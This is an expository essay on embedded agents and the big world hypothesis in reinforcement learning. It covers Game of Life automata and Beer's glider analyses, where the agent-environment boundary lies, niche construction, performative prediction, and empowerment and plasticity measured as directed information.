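*Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) showed that patterns in Life can repeat with any period. The blinker, a row of three live cells, alternates between horizontal and vertical with a period of 2. It fits in a 3 × 3 region and uses only two of that region's 512 configurations. Longer periods need more room, since a pattern confined to n cells cannot have a period above 2ⁿ. A period of a million, for example, needs at least 20 cells.

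An automaton that receives varying input may never repeat. For example, suppose a one-cell memory stores the latest input and outputs it one step later. If the inputs are the binary digits of π, the outputs are the same digits with a delay, and they never settle into a cycle. The memory keeps returning to each of its two configurations, but what happens next depends on the next input, which is not always the same. Life could supply these inputs because it is a universal environment, so it can contain a pattern that computes the digits of π and sends them across the grid.

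The proof of Proposition 3 ends with the claim that an automaton cannot produce any behaviour with a period longer than |Θ|. In the paper's notation, Θ is a set of cells, so |Θ| would be 10 in our example, yet ten isolated cells could cycle through all 1,024 configurations before repeating. The argument only makes sense if |Θ| means the number of configurations. Even then, the claim is true only for an automaton without varying input. The one-cell memory has two configurations, but if its input has a period of 1,000, so does its output. With ten cells and an input of period p, the output can have a period of up to 1,024 × p, because the position in the input's cycle and the configuration of the memory together determine what comes next.

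The proposition still holds after this correction. When its input is constant, an automaton with 1,024 configurations cannot produce an output with a period of 1,025. The automaton also cannot perform some tasks with varying input. Ten cells can reproduce a stream of binary inputs ten steps late, but an eleven-step delay would require 2,048 configurations.

Lewandowski and colleagues also use the theory of computation to compare the agent with its environment. An embedded automaton is a finite-state machine, and no finite-state machine can check, for strings of any length, whether a run of zeros is followed by equally many ones, because after enough zeros, two different counts must leave it in the same configuration. The environment has unlimited room and can perform this check and any other computation. The comparison is correct, but it applies to every physical computer with a fixed memory,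 so it doesn't show how much the limit restricts an agent on any particular task.

A finite, deterministic agent that receives no outside input cannot keep changing in new ways forever, however strongly its objective favours change. If a finite, deterministic agent never settles into a cycle, at least part of the novelty in its behaviour must come from its environment.

### Limits of size and speed

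Besides finite memory, an automaton embedded in its environment has a minimum size and a simulation overhead. It takes up some number of cells, so it cannot sense and affect arbitrarily small parts of its environment separately. The environment may also need many steps to carry out one step of the automaton.

One example in Life is the OTCA metapixel, a large pattern that imitates a single cell of Life, including its response to its neighbours. According to *OTCA metapixel*, a page from the wiki of Life enthusiasts, Brice Due built it in 2005 and 2006. Each metapixel is a square 2,048 cells wide and takes 35,328 steps of the underlying grid to complete one of its own. Ghassaei (2020) shows a 15 × 15 array of metapixels running a pattern that repeats every eight steps, so each repeat takes 282,624 steps of the underlying grid. Ghassaei points out that smaller and faster designs exist.

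A machine this slow misses most of what happens around it. Its surroundings can change more than 35,000 times before it finishes responding to one input. Longer calculations take more steps of the environment, a delay that the standard formalism leaves out.

Slowness also makes the boundary condition much harder to satisfy. For a region 2,048 cells wide and a horizon of 35,328 steps, the ring contains about 5.3 billion cells, roughly 1,260 times as many as the region. An agent that satisfied Proposition 2 at this scale would have to receive all of them as a single observation. A metapixel needs just eight bits per step, one for each neighbour, but only because we assume that it is surrounded by other metapixels.

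### What the construction establishes

Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent can be part of an environment and still face something like a POMDP, and that its memory is then smaller than the environment. AIXI, by contrast, is unbounded. Lewandowski and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring gave AIXI an embedded formulation in 2012 but did not consider how to learn with limited capacity.

The agent is infinitely smaller than its world because the agent is finite and the space is infinite, and this would be true even if the update rule were trivial. On a grid where every cell dies at the first step, any finite region is infinitely smaller than its world but has nothing to learn. A universal rule can't be this trivial, because some starting patterns must lead to behaviour as complicated as any computation, though the agent's world may not start from one of those patterns.

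If our ten-cell automaton stays intact on an otherwise empty Life grid, it repeats within 1,024 steps because nothing arrives from outside. Any gliders it sends out, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally, meet nothing and never come back. Kumar and colleagues' test of non-stationarity was whether observations give the agent new information. Here they don't, even though the environment is universal. Busier surroundings can also settle down. The R-pentomino, another five-cell pattern, produces unpredictable-looking activity for 1,103 steps and then leaves only still, blinking and gliding patterns.

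Even the tape from Proposition 1 is a universal-local environment, given some convention for tapes with more than one head, since each position's next symbol depends only on that position and its two neighbours. This tape changes only next to the head, so an agent anywhere else would not change until the head arrived.

So whether an embedded agent faces a big world, in the sense that matters for learning, depends on both the rule and the pattern around the agent. It also depends on the agent's goal, as in the thermostat example. The goal is supplied separately, as an objective called interactivity.

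The definition also assumes that the automaton survives. If u is whatever the grid does to the cells in Θ, the automaton cannot be destroyed, because the cells are always there, and even a completely dead region is still an automaton with a trivial update function. But if u is a program that somebody built into those cells, one badly placed glider may ruin it, after which the region no longer computes u. Assuming survival is a large assumption for a real robot, because keeping its own hardware working is part of its task.

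### Where the boundary lies

The rule of Life doesn't mark out any cells as an agent, so someone has to choose the region Θ. Once they have, its boundary is exact, as Proposition 2 requires. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) describes embedded agents as lacking a crisp boundary, which is compatible with Proposition 2 because the exact boundary depends on that choice.

Almost any choice of cells satisfies the condition. For example, a 3 × 3 patch of dead cells in an empty part of the grid satisfies it with k = 1 if X is the surrounding ring and Y is one of the patch's own edge cells, so the patch is an embedded automaton interacting with a POMDP. The condition therefore restricts what counts as an agent very little, although it tightly restricts what counts as input. Lewandowski and colleagues compare their boundary to a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a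 system from its surroundings, but someone must also specify the system before identifying its Markov blanket.

Moving agents are also a problem for the definition because it ties an agent to fixed positions. A glider shifts by one cell diagonally every four steps, so it soon leaves any fixed set of cells, though most people would still call it the same glider. A robot that drives down a corridor would need a boundary that travels with it.

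Nan Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* gives an example in which the guarantee on a learner's reward depends on where the boundary is drawn. There are two equally likely situations and only one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 in both. If the step that hides the difference belongs to the agent, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong each time. If it belongs to the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the learner is exactly right. The learner earns an average of 0.5 under both descriptions, but a standard theorem guarantees at least 0.5 under the one in which the learner is right and only −0.5 under the other, which is worse than any possible outcome.

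The average reward of a fixed policy from a given start does not depend on where the boundary is drawn, because anyone can measure it by running the policy. The best possible policy may change, however, because a finer boundary gives the agent more information to act on. Jiang considers an extreme case in which the environment's state includes the computer's random-number generator, so a game that looked random becomes deterministic. An expert who could see the generator might play perfectly, but its moves could be useless as lessons for a learner who sees only the screen. Life as a whole is also deterministic, so if an embedded agent finds its surroundings random, its input must leave something out.

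Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. An observer sets this frame by making four choices: where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables determine whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. The choice about goals matters because a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees, for instance, can pass for a system with that goal. On boundaries, they repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Harutyunyan's 2020 essay *What is an agent?* noted that the agent's boundary could plausibly include the stick or leave it out.

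Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work, but it explains what the dead 3 × 3 patch lacks. Proposition 2 helps with the boundary but doesn't specify goals or which changes count as adaptation, and these distinguish a learning robot from a patch of empty grid. I would not conclude that all boundaries are equally good.

A boundary that cut a robot's processor in half would make the robot much harder to predict than one drawn around its casing. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one way to choose between frames.

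The best place to draw the boundary between agent and environment may also change over time. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better. For example, someone who has just picked up Bohr's stick looks at and feels the stick itself, but after some practice they use it to feel their surroundings.

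Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, question the strict separation of agent and environment. They draw on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and so is part of his mind. Critics such as Adams and Aizawa reply that even close use of a notebook does not make it part of the person. Harutyunyan and her co-authors take from the debate that an agent can improve its situation by arranging its surroundings as well as by improving its internal state.

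This matters for Proposition 3 because the agent's capacity depends on whether the notebook counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. If our ten-cell automaton can also write on ten cells outside its memory and read them back later, the combined system has 2²⁰ configurations, more than a million instead of 1,024. With an unlimited supply of such cells, the limit disappears, because a Turing machine is a finite-state control that reads and writes on an unbounded tape. A delivery robot with a tiny memory could in principle carry out any computation by leaving chalk marks along an endless corridor, provided that nobody wiped them off. It would be slow, because it would have to drive back to each mark to read it.

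## How an agent's actions change its surroundings and itself

An embedded automaton occupies a fixed set of cells, so it cannot move or be removed. A glider in the Game of Life, by contrast, travels across the grid, and most encounters destroy it. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer examined the glider as a minimal model of a living thing. A glider has no goals and no memory beyond its current shape, but it is small enough for a computer to list everything its immediate surroundings could do to it. The results show how a system and its environment limit each other's next states even when neither is learning.

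### Which surroundings a glider survives

Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, defines a glider as its five live cells plus the dead cells that touch them, 22 cells in all. He includes the dead cells because the pattern continues only if they are dead. A glider alternates between two forms as it travels, a wedge and a rocket. Each form has four orientations and two mirror images, which makes 16 configurations. Another 24 cells surround the glider. Each is live or dead, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible immediate surroundings. Beer computed how each of these surroundings affects each form in a single step, with the rest of the grid empty.

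Nearly all of the surroundings destroy the glider. Its wedge form survives 72,440 of them (0.43%) and its rocket form survives 22,496 (0.13%). In 8,320 of the surroundings it survives, the wedge carries on as it would on an empty grid. In the other 64,120, it turns into a configuration it would not otherwise have reached, and many of these configurations head in the opposite direction. The outcome depends on both the glider's form and its surroundings. For example, 21,112 surroundings only reorient a wedge but would destroy a rocket.

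The rule of Life explains these numbers. In one kind of encounter, the wedge becomes a rocket heading back the way it came. This requires a certain dead cell to stay dead even though it touches three of the glider's live cells, which would normally bring it to life. The surroundings must therefore supply a fourth live neighbour. Another dead cell has two live neighbours, so the surroundings must not supply a third. Beer worked through all such constraints and found that one surrounding cell must be live, six must be dead, six must form one of four patterns, and the remaining eleven make no difference. That gives 4 × 2¹¹ = 8,192 surroundings, the same number he had found by trying them all.

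### Structural coupling

An experimenter who could reset the surroundings at every step could steer the glider from any of its 16 configurations to any other in at most four steps. On a real grid, nobody resets the surrounding cells. They follow the same rule as the glider, and its live cells are among their neighbours, so the glider's present form affects what it meets next. To measure the difference this makes, Beer started a wedge in each possible arrangement of surrounding cells, then let the whole grid run without resetting it.

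| Steps | Initial surroundings in which the wedge survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72,440 |
| 2 | 4,458 |
| 5 | 2,362 |
| More than 10 | 2,241 |

The wedge could go through 208 different five-step sequences of encounters if its surroundings were freely chosen, but only five of those sequences occur when the grid runs by itself. After the second step, every glider that is still intact travels on as if the grid were empty.

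The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the vocabulary that Beer applies here. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, distinguishes a system's organization (the relations that make it the kind of thing it is) from its structure (its actual parts and relations at a given moment). A perturbation changes the structure but leaves the organization intact, while a destructive interaction changes the organization, so the system is no longer that kind of thing. Maturana also holds that an outside event only triggers a change, and that the system's structure determines which change follows. For example, the same surroundings reorient a wedge but destroy a rocket.

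Structural coupling is the process by which a surviving system and its environment keep changing each other, so that each narrows the changes open to the other. We can work out both halves of this process in a small enough universe. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) graphed how a glider responds to every state of its environment and how the environment responds to the glider, then used the two graphs to derive every possible life of a glider in that universe.

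Maturana and Varela conclude that any system that persists must change in a way that fits its environment. The table suggests a modest reading of this. The 2,241 surviving gliders fit their surroundings because the other cases are no longer counted, not because any glider improved. A good match between an agent and its environment is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything.

However, a surviving glider carries a record of its past. When the grid runs by itself, the glider's configuration always identifies the kinds of encounter it has been through, which Beer found somewhat surprising and would not expect in arbitrary environments. The record is short, because telling five histories apart takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. If an experimenter imposes the surroundings instead, different histories start to lead to the same configuration after three steps.

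### Self-maintenance

A living cell survives only by continually replacing its own parts. Maturana and Varela call such a system autopoietic, or self-producing. Its network of processes produces the components that sustain the network and form its boundary. A cell's chemical reactions, for example, build the membrane that holds them together. In the Game of Life's glider, the live and dead grid cells at each step produce those at the next.

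*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) maps this network completely. The network contains 352 processes, each of which sets a cell's next value from the values around it, and 5,912 links by which the product of one process helps enable another. Thirty-two of the processes produce only cells that the glider leaves behind.

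They used the map to derive the conditions under which a glider survives. These conditions follow from how the glider works, whereas most models of survival impose them from outside, as when a programmer declares a simulated robot dead once its battery falls below 5%. Beer and his co-authors argue that a system's survival conditions can follow from how it works only if the system is made from some underlying material into which it can fall apart. *The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and illustrates all three with a glider.

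The derivation also shows that the glider cannot detect how close it is to destruction. Its survival depends partly on a second ring of 32 cells, to which it is not sensitive. The glider's next position overlaps the first ring, and the second ring helps determine what will be there. When both rings were allowed to vary, only about 1 in 790 of the arrangements that contain a glider still contained one a step later. The cells that matter also change from one transition to the next. Similarly, a robot designer who picks battery charge as the one variable to protect is simplifying, because wheel grip may matter more on a wet ramp.

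In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production alone gives a system only two conditions, alive or dead. He thought that to do better or worse, a system must also regulate itself with respect to the limits of its survival, a capacity he called adaptivity. In the 2014 study, Beer replied that a glider does more than survive or perish. An encounter it survives affects its configuration, and therefore what it can survive next, so it behaves as if past experience were changing its responses. Beer concluded that no separate mechanism for adaptation is needed.

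This reply shows that fixed dynamics can produce behaviour that depends on history, as a fixed program with a memory can, but not that the behaviour improves. Nothing in the glider's rule favours configurations that survive more encounters, and the wedge, the hardier form, turns into the rocket at the next undisturbed step. Under Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning, a designer could treat the glider's whole table of responses as a single fixed behaviour, in which case the glider never learns.

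### Changes that outlast the action

Some of Beer's gliders leave behind a block, a square of four live cells that stays in place indefinitely because each cell has three live neighbours. These gliders never return to their blocks, but an agent that returns to what it left behind can use it.

In niche construction, organisms alter their environment in ways that affect their own later lives or those of their descendants. A beaver dams a stream, and the pond that forms keeps predators away from the entrance to its lodge. The dam can outlast its builder, so the next generation grows up beside a pond instead of a stream. The dam also needs repair, and if it breaks, a beaver that relies on deep water is exposed to predators. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) lists niche construction among the research topics that have made agency a central question in biology again.

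An agent can also change its surroundings to store information. Otto's notebook and the robot's chalk marks, described earlier, both add to a limited internal memory. Suppose a parcel is in one of 20 storerooms, and a faulty lift takes the delivery robot to a random storeroom each time. If the robot keeps no record, every search has a 1 in 20 chance of success, so it needs 20 searches on average. If it records which rooms it has searched, it can skip them and needs an average of 10.5 searches.

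An internal record of this kind takes 20 bits, one for each room. But if the rooms look alike, the bits are useless, because the robot can't tell which bit applies to the room it is in. A chalk cross on the door of each searched room avoids both problems. The robot follows the rule "search if there is no cross, then draw one". It needs 10.5 searches on average and stores nothing internally. The cross works partly because the robot finds it at the room it refers to.

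The robot now depends on the chalk. If a cleaner wipes the doors every night, the robot repeats searches it has already made. If somebody else draws a cross on an unsearched door, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the parcel is in that room, in which case the robot will never find it. Marks can also last too long. When ants find food, they lay a scent trail that evaporates unless other ants renew it, so trails to exhausted sources fade. But a chalk cross would keep the robot out of a room even after a new parcel had arrived there.

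The marks also make the environment more complicated. A POMDP of the building must now include every combination of crosses on 20 doors, which multiplies the number of states by about a million. The robot's rule is simpler than before, but modeling the whole building would be harder.

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues set a capacity limit that covers only the agent state, so a robot with no internal memory satisfies it. Such a robot can still respond to something it did last week if it left a mark then and can see that mark now. Their proposed big world simulator leaves out this possibility because its agents observe but do not act. An agent that can leave marks in its environment might therefore need to relearn less than their results suggest.

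An agent can get information from its environment without having stored it there first. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that the world is its own best model, since the most detailed and current information about the world is always in the world itself. A robot doesn't have to remember whether a door is open if it can look. But it has to be there to look, so this works better for deciding whether to enter a room than for choosing between two distant routes.

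### Agents that change their own limits

Instead of writing on its surroundings, an agent may improve its own equipment. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, includes this in a formal model by splitting each action into two parts. One part, Uₜ, acts on the environment. The other, Vₜ, acts on the agent's own limits on sensing, acting and computing. If cₜ is one of these limits, such as the resolution of a camera, then

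cₜ₊₁ ~ p(cₜ, Vₜ),

which means that the next limit depends, with some randomness, on the present limit and on what the agent does about it. Sensing, acting, computing and storing all have a cost, which the model subtracts from the agent's reward.

This model goes beyond the standard formalism, where the agent's equipment never changes. But it splits each action into two separate parts. Uₜ changes only the environment, while Vₜ directly changes only the agent's limits. A robot's chalk mark on a door doesn't fit this split, because it changes the door and also extends the robot's memory. The environment also can't change the limits by itself, so the model can't represent water leaking onto a memory chip.

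Csaky's working draft proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them. One hypothesis is that an agent will devote resources to better sensors and controls as long as the long-run gains in learning and control outweigh the resources used. Another is that if an agent must keep operating and each update to its policy uses resources, it will be pushed to predict better so that it needs fewer updates. If so, being embedded would lead an agent to adapt less in one respect, although it would still learn whenever the expected benefit outweighed the resources required. Csaky would count it as evidence against the second hypothesis if tighter constraints simply made the agent's behaviour collapse.

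### Predictions that change the data

A learner can change its environment just by making predictions, if people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, if a canteen forecasts high demand and cooks more food, the full counters may attract more customers. This shifts the data the learner sees. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data, but the retrained learner's predictions then shift the data again.

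Consider a learner that predicts a single number, θ. The outcomes then have mean 1 + eθ, where e measures how strongly they respond to the prediction. After each round, the learner adopts the mean of the latest outcomes as its new prediction, which minimises the squared error on those outcomes:

θₙ₊₁ = 1 + eθₙ.

The results depend on e.

| e | Predictions, starting from 0 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
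| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, … | They approach 2 |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, … | They approach 2/3 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | They grow without limit |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | They alternate forever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, … | They grow ever faster |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, … | They swing ever more widely |

After n rounds, the mean outcome differs from the prediction by eⁿ. With e = 0.5 the difference halves each round, and with e = 1.5 it grows by half.

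Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. In the first row of the table, the stable prediction is 2, because it produces outcomes with a mean of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Their general result gives conditions under which repeated retraining must reach such a point. It uses three quantities:

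- The sensitivity s limits how much the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters change by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most s × d. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other.
- The number m is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. It must be greater than zero, which ensures that each set of data has a single best fit.
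- The number b limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the parameters change.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if

s < m ÷ b,

and the distance to that point then shrinks by a factor of at least s × b ÷ m in every round. In the example, with loss ½(z − θ)² for an outcome z, both m and b equal 1 and s is the size of e without its sign, so the condition is that e lies between −1 and 1. The theorem assumes that the learner sees the complete distribution of outcomes in each round and finds the exact best fit. It also assumes that the data depend only on the model currently in use.

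Perdomo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that if any one of them fails, some problem exists on which retraining doesn't converge. Retraining may still converge on other problems. Suppose e = 1.5 but the canteen has only enough seats for a mean of 10. The predictions go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125, 10 and then stay at 10, even though s is too large for the theorem to apply.

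The curvature condition rules out most neural networks, because their loss does not have such a simple shape as a function of their weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures how the data respond to a network's predictions rather than to its weights, and can therefore prove convergence without that condition. Neither version explains why people react as they do. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that performative prediction assumes the data respond smoothly, whereas related theories derive the response from what people want.

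### When the feedback lets learning settle

A learner may settle on a model that isn't the best one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes performative stability from performative optimality, which means having the lowest error after accounting for the model's own effect on the data. The two coincide in the example above. Now suppose that e = 0.5 and that the outcomes also vary more as the prediction rises, with a standard deviation of half the prediction. Retraining still leads to 2, where the mean squared error is 1. A prediction of 1 would be too low by 0.5 on average, but the outcomes would vary less, so the error would be only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Retraining does not settle on this better prediction because it ignores how the prediction affects the data.

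Perdomo and colleagues show that when a model affects the data only weakly, stable models are close to optimal ones, and in that sense have nearly minimal loss.

Even in the rows of the table that never settle, feedback does not make endless adaptation necessary. With e = −1, the learner alternates between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong by 1 every time, but a constant prediction of 0.5 would always match the mean. With e = 1.5, a learner that accounted for its own influence could solve θ = 1 + 1.5θ, predict −2 and stop. With e = 1, every prediction misses the mean by 1, so changing it gains nothing. More generally in this setting, if the data in each round depend only on the model in use, and some model has the lowest error on the data it produces, then no sequence of changing models can have a lower average error than keeping that one.

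Smaller updates help in some cases. If e = −1.5 and the learner moves only halfway to the latest mean, its predictions go 0, 0.5, 0.375, 0.406 and approach the stable value of 0.4. With e = 1.5, smaller steps only delay the growth, because every step leads away from −2.

A learner whose predictions affect its environment needs to keep learning if the environment's response to them keeps changing. This is much harder when feedback is strong, because a small change in e then moves the stable prediction a long way. If e rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the stable prediction moves from 2 to 2.5. If e rises from 0.9 to 0.95, half as large a change, the stable prediction moves from 10 to 20. A learner that had settled on a prediction would have to start adjusting it again, unless it could predict the change in e from what it already knew. The response may keep changing because furniture wears out, marks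 accumulate, or the people and machines that react to the predictions are themselves learning.

Lasting changes also violate the assumption behind the argument for a single best model. If today's outcomes depend on last month's predictions as well as today's, the best prediction can vary with that history. Whether the learner must then keep adjusting depends on its memory, as it did with the alternating sequence of ones and zeros.

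### Adapting within a repertoire and changing it

In all these retraining examples, the learner picks a number from a range that its designer chose in advance. Living things do more than this according to enactive theories of mind, which grew out of Maturana and Varela's work and treat perception as something an organism does by acting. Rafiee and Sutton argue that an agent must keep interacting with a world that no internal model can fully capture, an idea they connect to the big world hypothesis. They also ask whether an agent's standard of success comes from the agent itself. An organism has to keep itself alive, so events matter to it according to how they affect its survival. They find that reinforcement learning resembles the enactive view in some ways, notably in that the agent learns from its own actions, but that the two are not equivalent.

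López-Díaz and Gershenson count a system as an agent only if it regulates its interactions with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. Persistence is not enough, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all maintain a stable pattern. To be open-ended, a system must also change its space of possibilities by rebuilding the variables it responds to, its means of measuring and acting, and the norms that define its survival. A glider does not do this, because Beer's graph already contains every configuration it can take and every transition it can survive.

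A fuller description can turn any new possibility into an old one. If the delivery robot builds itself a gripper, a designer who modeled only the original robot will find that its set of actions has grown. But if the designer modeled the whole building in full physical detail, the gripper was always one of the possible arrangements of matter, and the robot moved from one state to another under unchanged physical laws. The choice of basis raises the same problem for Abel and colleagues' definition of continual learning.

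But once the agent's boundary is fixed, a change of repertoire can have measurable effects. If the ten-cell automaton gained an eleventh cell, it could reproduce its inputs eleven steps late. Retraining can't achieve this, because it only selects among the behaviours that ten cells allow. So there is a real difference between adapting within a repertoire and enlarging it, at least where the repertoire depends on a physical limit that the agent can change.

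This supports only part of the enactive claim. Extra memory or a new gripper changes what the robot can do, but the robot still earns a reward of 1 for each parcel. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require a change in norms, which has no counterpart in a model with a fixed reward. A larger repertoire doesn't imply endless learning either, because the robot that marks storeroom doors gains a new ability by following the same rule every day.

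## Measuring influence in both directions: plasticity and empowerment

Information theory measures influence in bits, whatever physical form the influence takes, so the same unit applies to a chalk cross on a door, a collision with a glider and a canteen's forecast. Researchers can use it to measure how much an environment influences an agent (the agent's plasticity) and how much the agent influences its environment (its empowerment), and to ask whether both can be high at once.

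### Entropy, mutual information and direction

The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain it is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten flips have 10 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information, which Kumar and colleagues used to measure capacity, is a difference between two entropies:

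I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Suppose Alice flips a fair coin and Bob writes down the result. If he never makes a mistake, the flip and his note share 1 bit of information. If he writes the wrong result 10% of the time, knowing the flip still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about his note, so they share 0.53 bits.

Mutual information has no direction, since I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X). Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions in which every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They prove that the best fixed policy shares exactly n log₂ m bits with the environment, which is 20 bits for ten states and four actions. This amount is the same whether the agent learned the policy or a designer installed it.

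In 1990 James Massey defined directed information, which separates the two directions when two parties take turns. An agent and its environment take turns in this way, producing actions and observations in the order A₁, O₁, A₂, O₂ and so on. Write A[1:i] for the actions from step 1 to step i. The directed information from actions to observations over n steps is

I(A → O) = Σ I(A[1:i]; Oᵢ | O[1:i−1]), for i from 1 to n.

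Each term is the amount by which the actions so far help to predict the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already reveal. In the other direction,

I(O ↪ A) = Σ I(O[1:i−1]; Aᵢ | A[1:i−1]), for i from 2 to n.

The hooked arrow marks a delay of one step, because an action can depend only on earlier observations. In the coin example, 1 bit flows from Alice to Bob and none flows back.

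### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over what it will observe. For n steps, they defined it as the largest possible value of

I(A[1:n]; Oₙ)

over all ways of choosing the n actions at random. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the two extremes. If actions have no effect, empowerment is zero, and if an agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable results, it is log₂ N bits. A delivery robot at a crossing with four open corridors, each of which looks different, has 2 bits. If somebody locks one of them, it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The robot doesn't have to use these options. As *Empowerment* (2013) points out, the random choice that achieves the maximum is different from the agent's own behaviour.

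This definition assumes that the agent fixes all its actions in advance, and considers only the last observation. Philippe Capdepuy removed both restrictions in his 2011 thesis. His version is the largest value of I(A → O) that any agent in a set Λ can achieve, where the agents may react to what they observe along the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to score the options of a person working alongside a robot, because people watch what happens as they act.

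The two definitions can give very different results. If an environment copies each of an agent's binary actions for ten steps, the 2005 definition gives 1 bit because it counts only the last observation, while the 2011 definition gives 10 bits. Abel, Bowling and colleagues state in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) that the 2011 definition reduces to the 2005 one for agents that fix their actions in advance. But their proof ends with the information about all the observations, so the claim holds only if the 2005 definition also counts all of them.

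Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its observations, which are not always a good guide to the world. A robot that can cover its own camera has some control over what it observes, even if it can change nothing else. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) therefore distinguishes controlling a sensor reading directly from controlling it by changing the environment.

### Plasticity as the same measure reversed

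Abel, Bowling and their co-authors define plasticity as influence in the opposite direction, from observations to actions. They also wanted to measure it over any stretch of an agent's life, such as the influence of Monday's observations on Friday's actions. Massey's formula requires both sequences to start at step 1 and have the same length. Their generalised directed information drops this requirement:

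I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σ I(X[a:min(b, i)]; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1]), for i from max(a, c) to d.

The formula conditions on everything before the two intervals to remove common causes. Suppose that on Sunday the robot reads a notice saying the building will be closed all week. The notice predicts both the empty corridors the robot sees on Monday and its decision to stay on its charger on Friday. Because the formula takes Sunday's observation as known, it doesn't attribute the notice's influence to Monday's corridors. The result is zero if the supposed effect lies entirely before the supposed cause.

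The plasticity of an agent λ, for a set of environments E, is then

P(λ, E) = the maximum over e in E of I(O[a:b] → A[c:d]).

If E contains only one environment, this is the influence that its observations actually have on the agent. The hook on the arrow marks a delay, which is necessary when actions come first, as they do here. Without the delay, the formula would assign 10 bits of plasticity over ten steps to an agent that chooses each action by coin flip in an environment that copies the action back as an observation, because each observation matches the action that caused it. Csaky uses the same measure without the delay, which is correct for agents that observe before they act.

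An agent has no plasticity if it follows a fixed plan, acts entirely at random, or chooses its actions based only on the time or its own earlier actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (Hadi, 2026), a report of a talk by Abel, describes an experiment with a Q-learning agent that repeatedly chose between two options with uncertain payoffs. The agent's plasticity fell as the researchers made more of its choices random, and reached zero when all of them were random. In deep learning, however, "plasticity" usually means a network's ability to keep learning.

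The first main result is that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, and vice versa. Agents and environments are both functions from histories to probabilities, so each fits the definition of the other if we swap the words "action" and "observation". The environment's empowerment is therefore the information that flows from observations to actions, which is the agent's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob's bets is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

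This follows directly from the definitions, and in the published abstract Abel and colleagues present it as one measure with its direction reversed. But it usefully implies that if an environment does not respond to its agent's actions, the agent has zero empowerment, however it is designed.

### Why the two influences share a limit

The second main result is a limit on their sum. It rests on a conservation law that Massey and Massey proved in 2005:

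I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O ↪ A).

To see why, start from the fact that I(A; O) equals H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O), where A and O are the complete sequences and H(A, O) is the entropy of the whole exchange. Each of these entropies is a sum over steps. At step i, the action contributes

H(Aᵢ | A[1:i−1]) − H(Aᵢ | A[1:i−1], O[1:i−1]),

which is how much the earlier observations help to predict it, and so is one term of I(O ↪ A). The observation contributes

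H(Oᵢ | O[1:i−1]) − H(Oᵢ | O[1:i−1], A[1:i]),

which is one term of I(A → O). Nothing else is left over. Abel and his co-authors extend the law to any pair of intervals.

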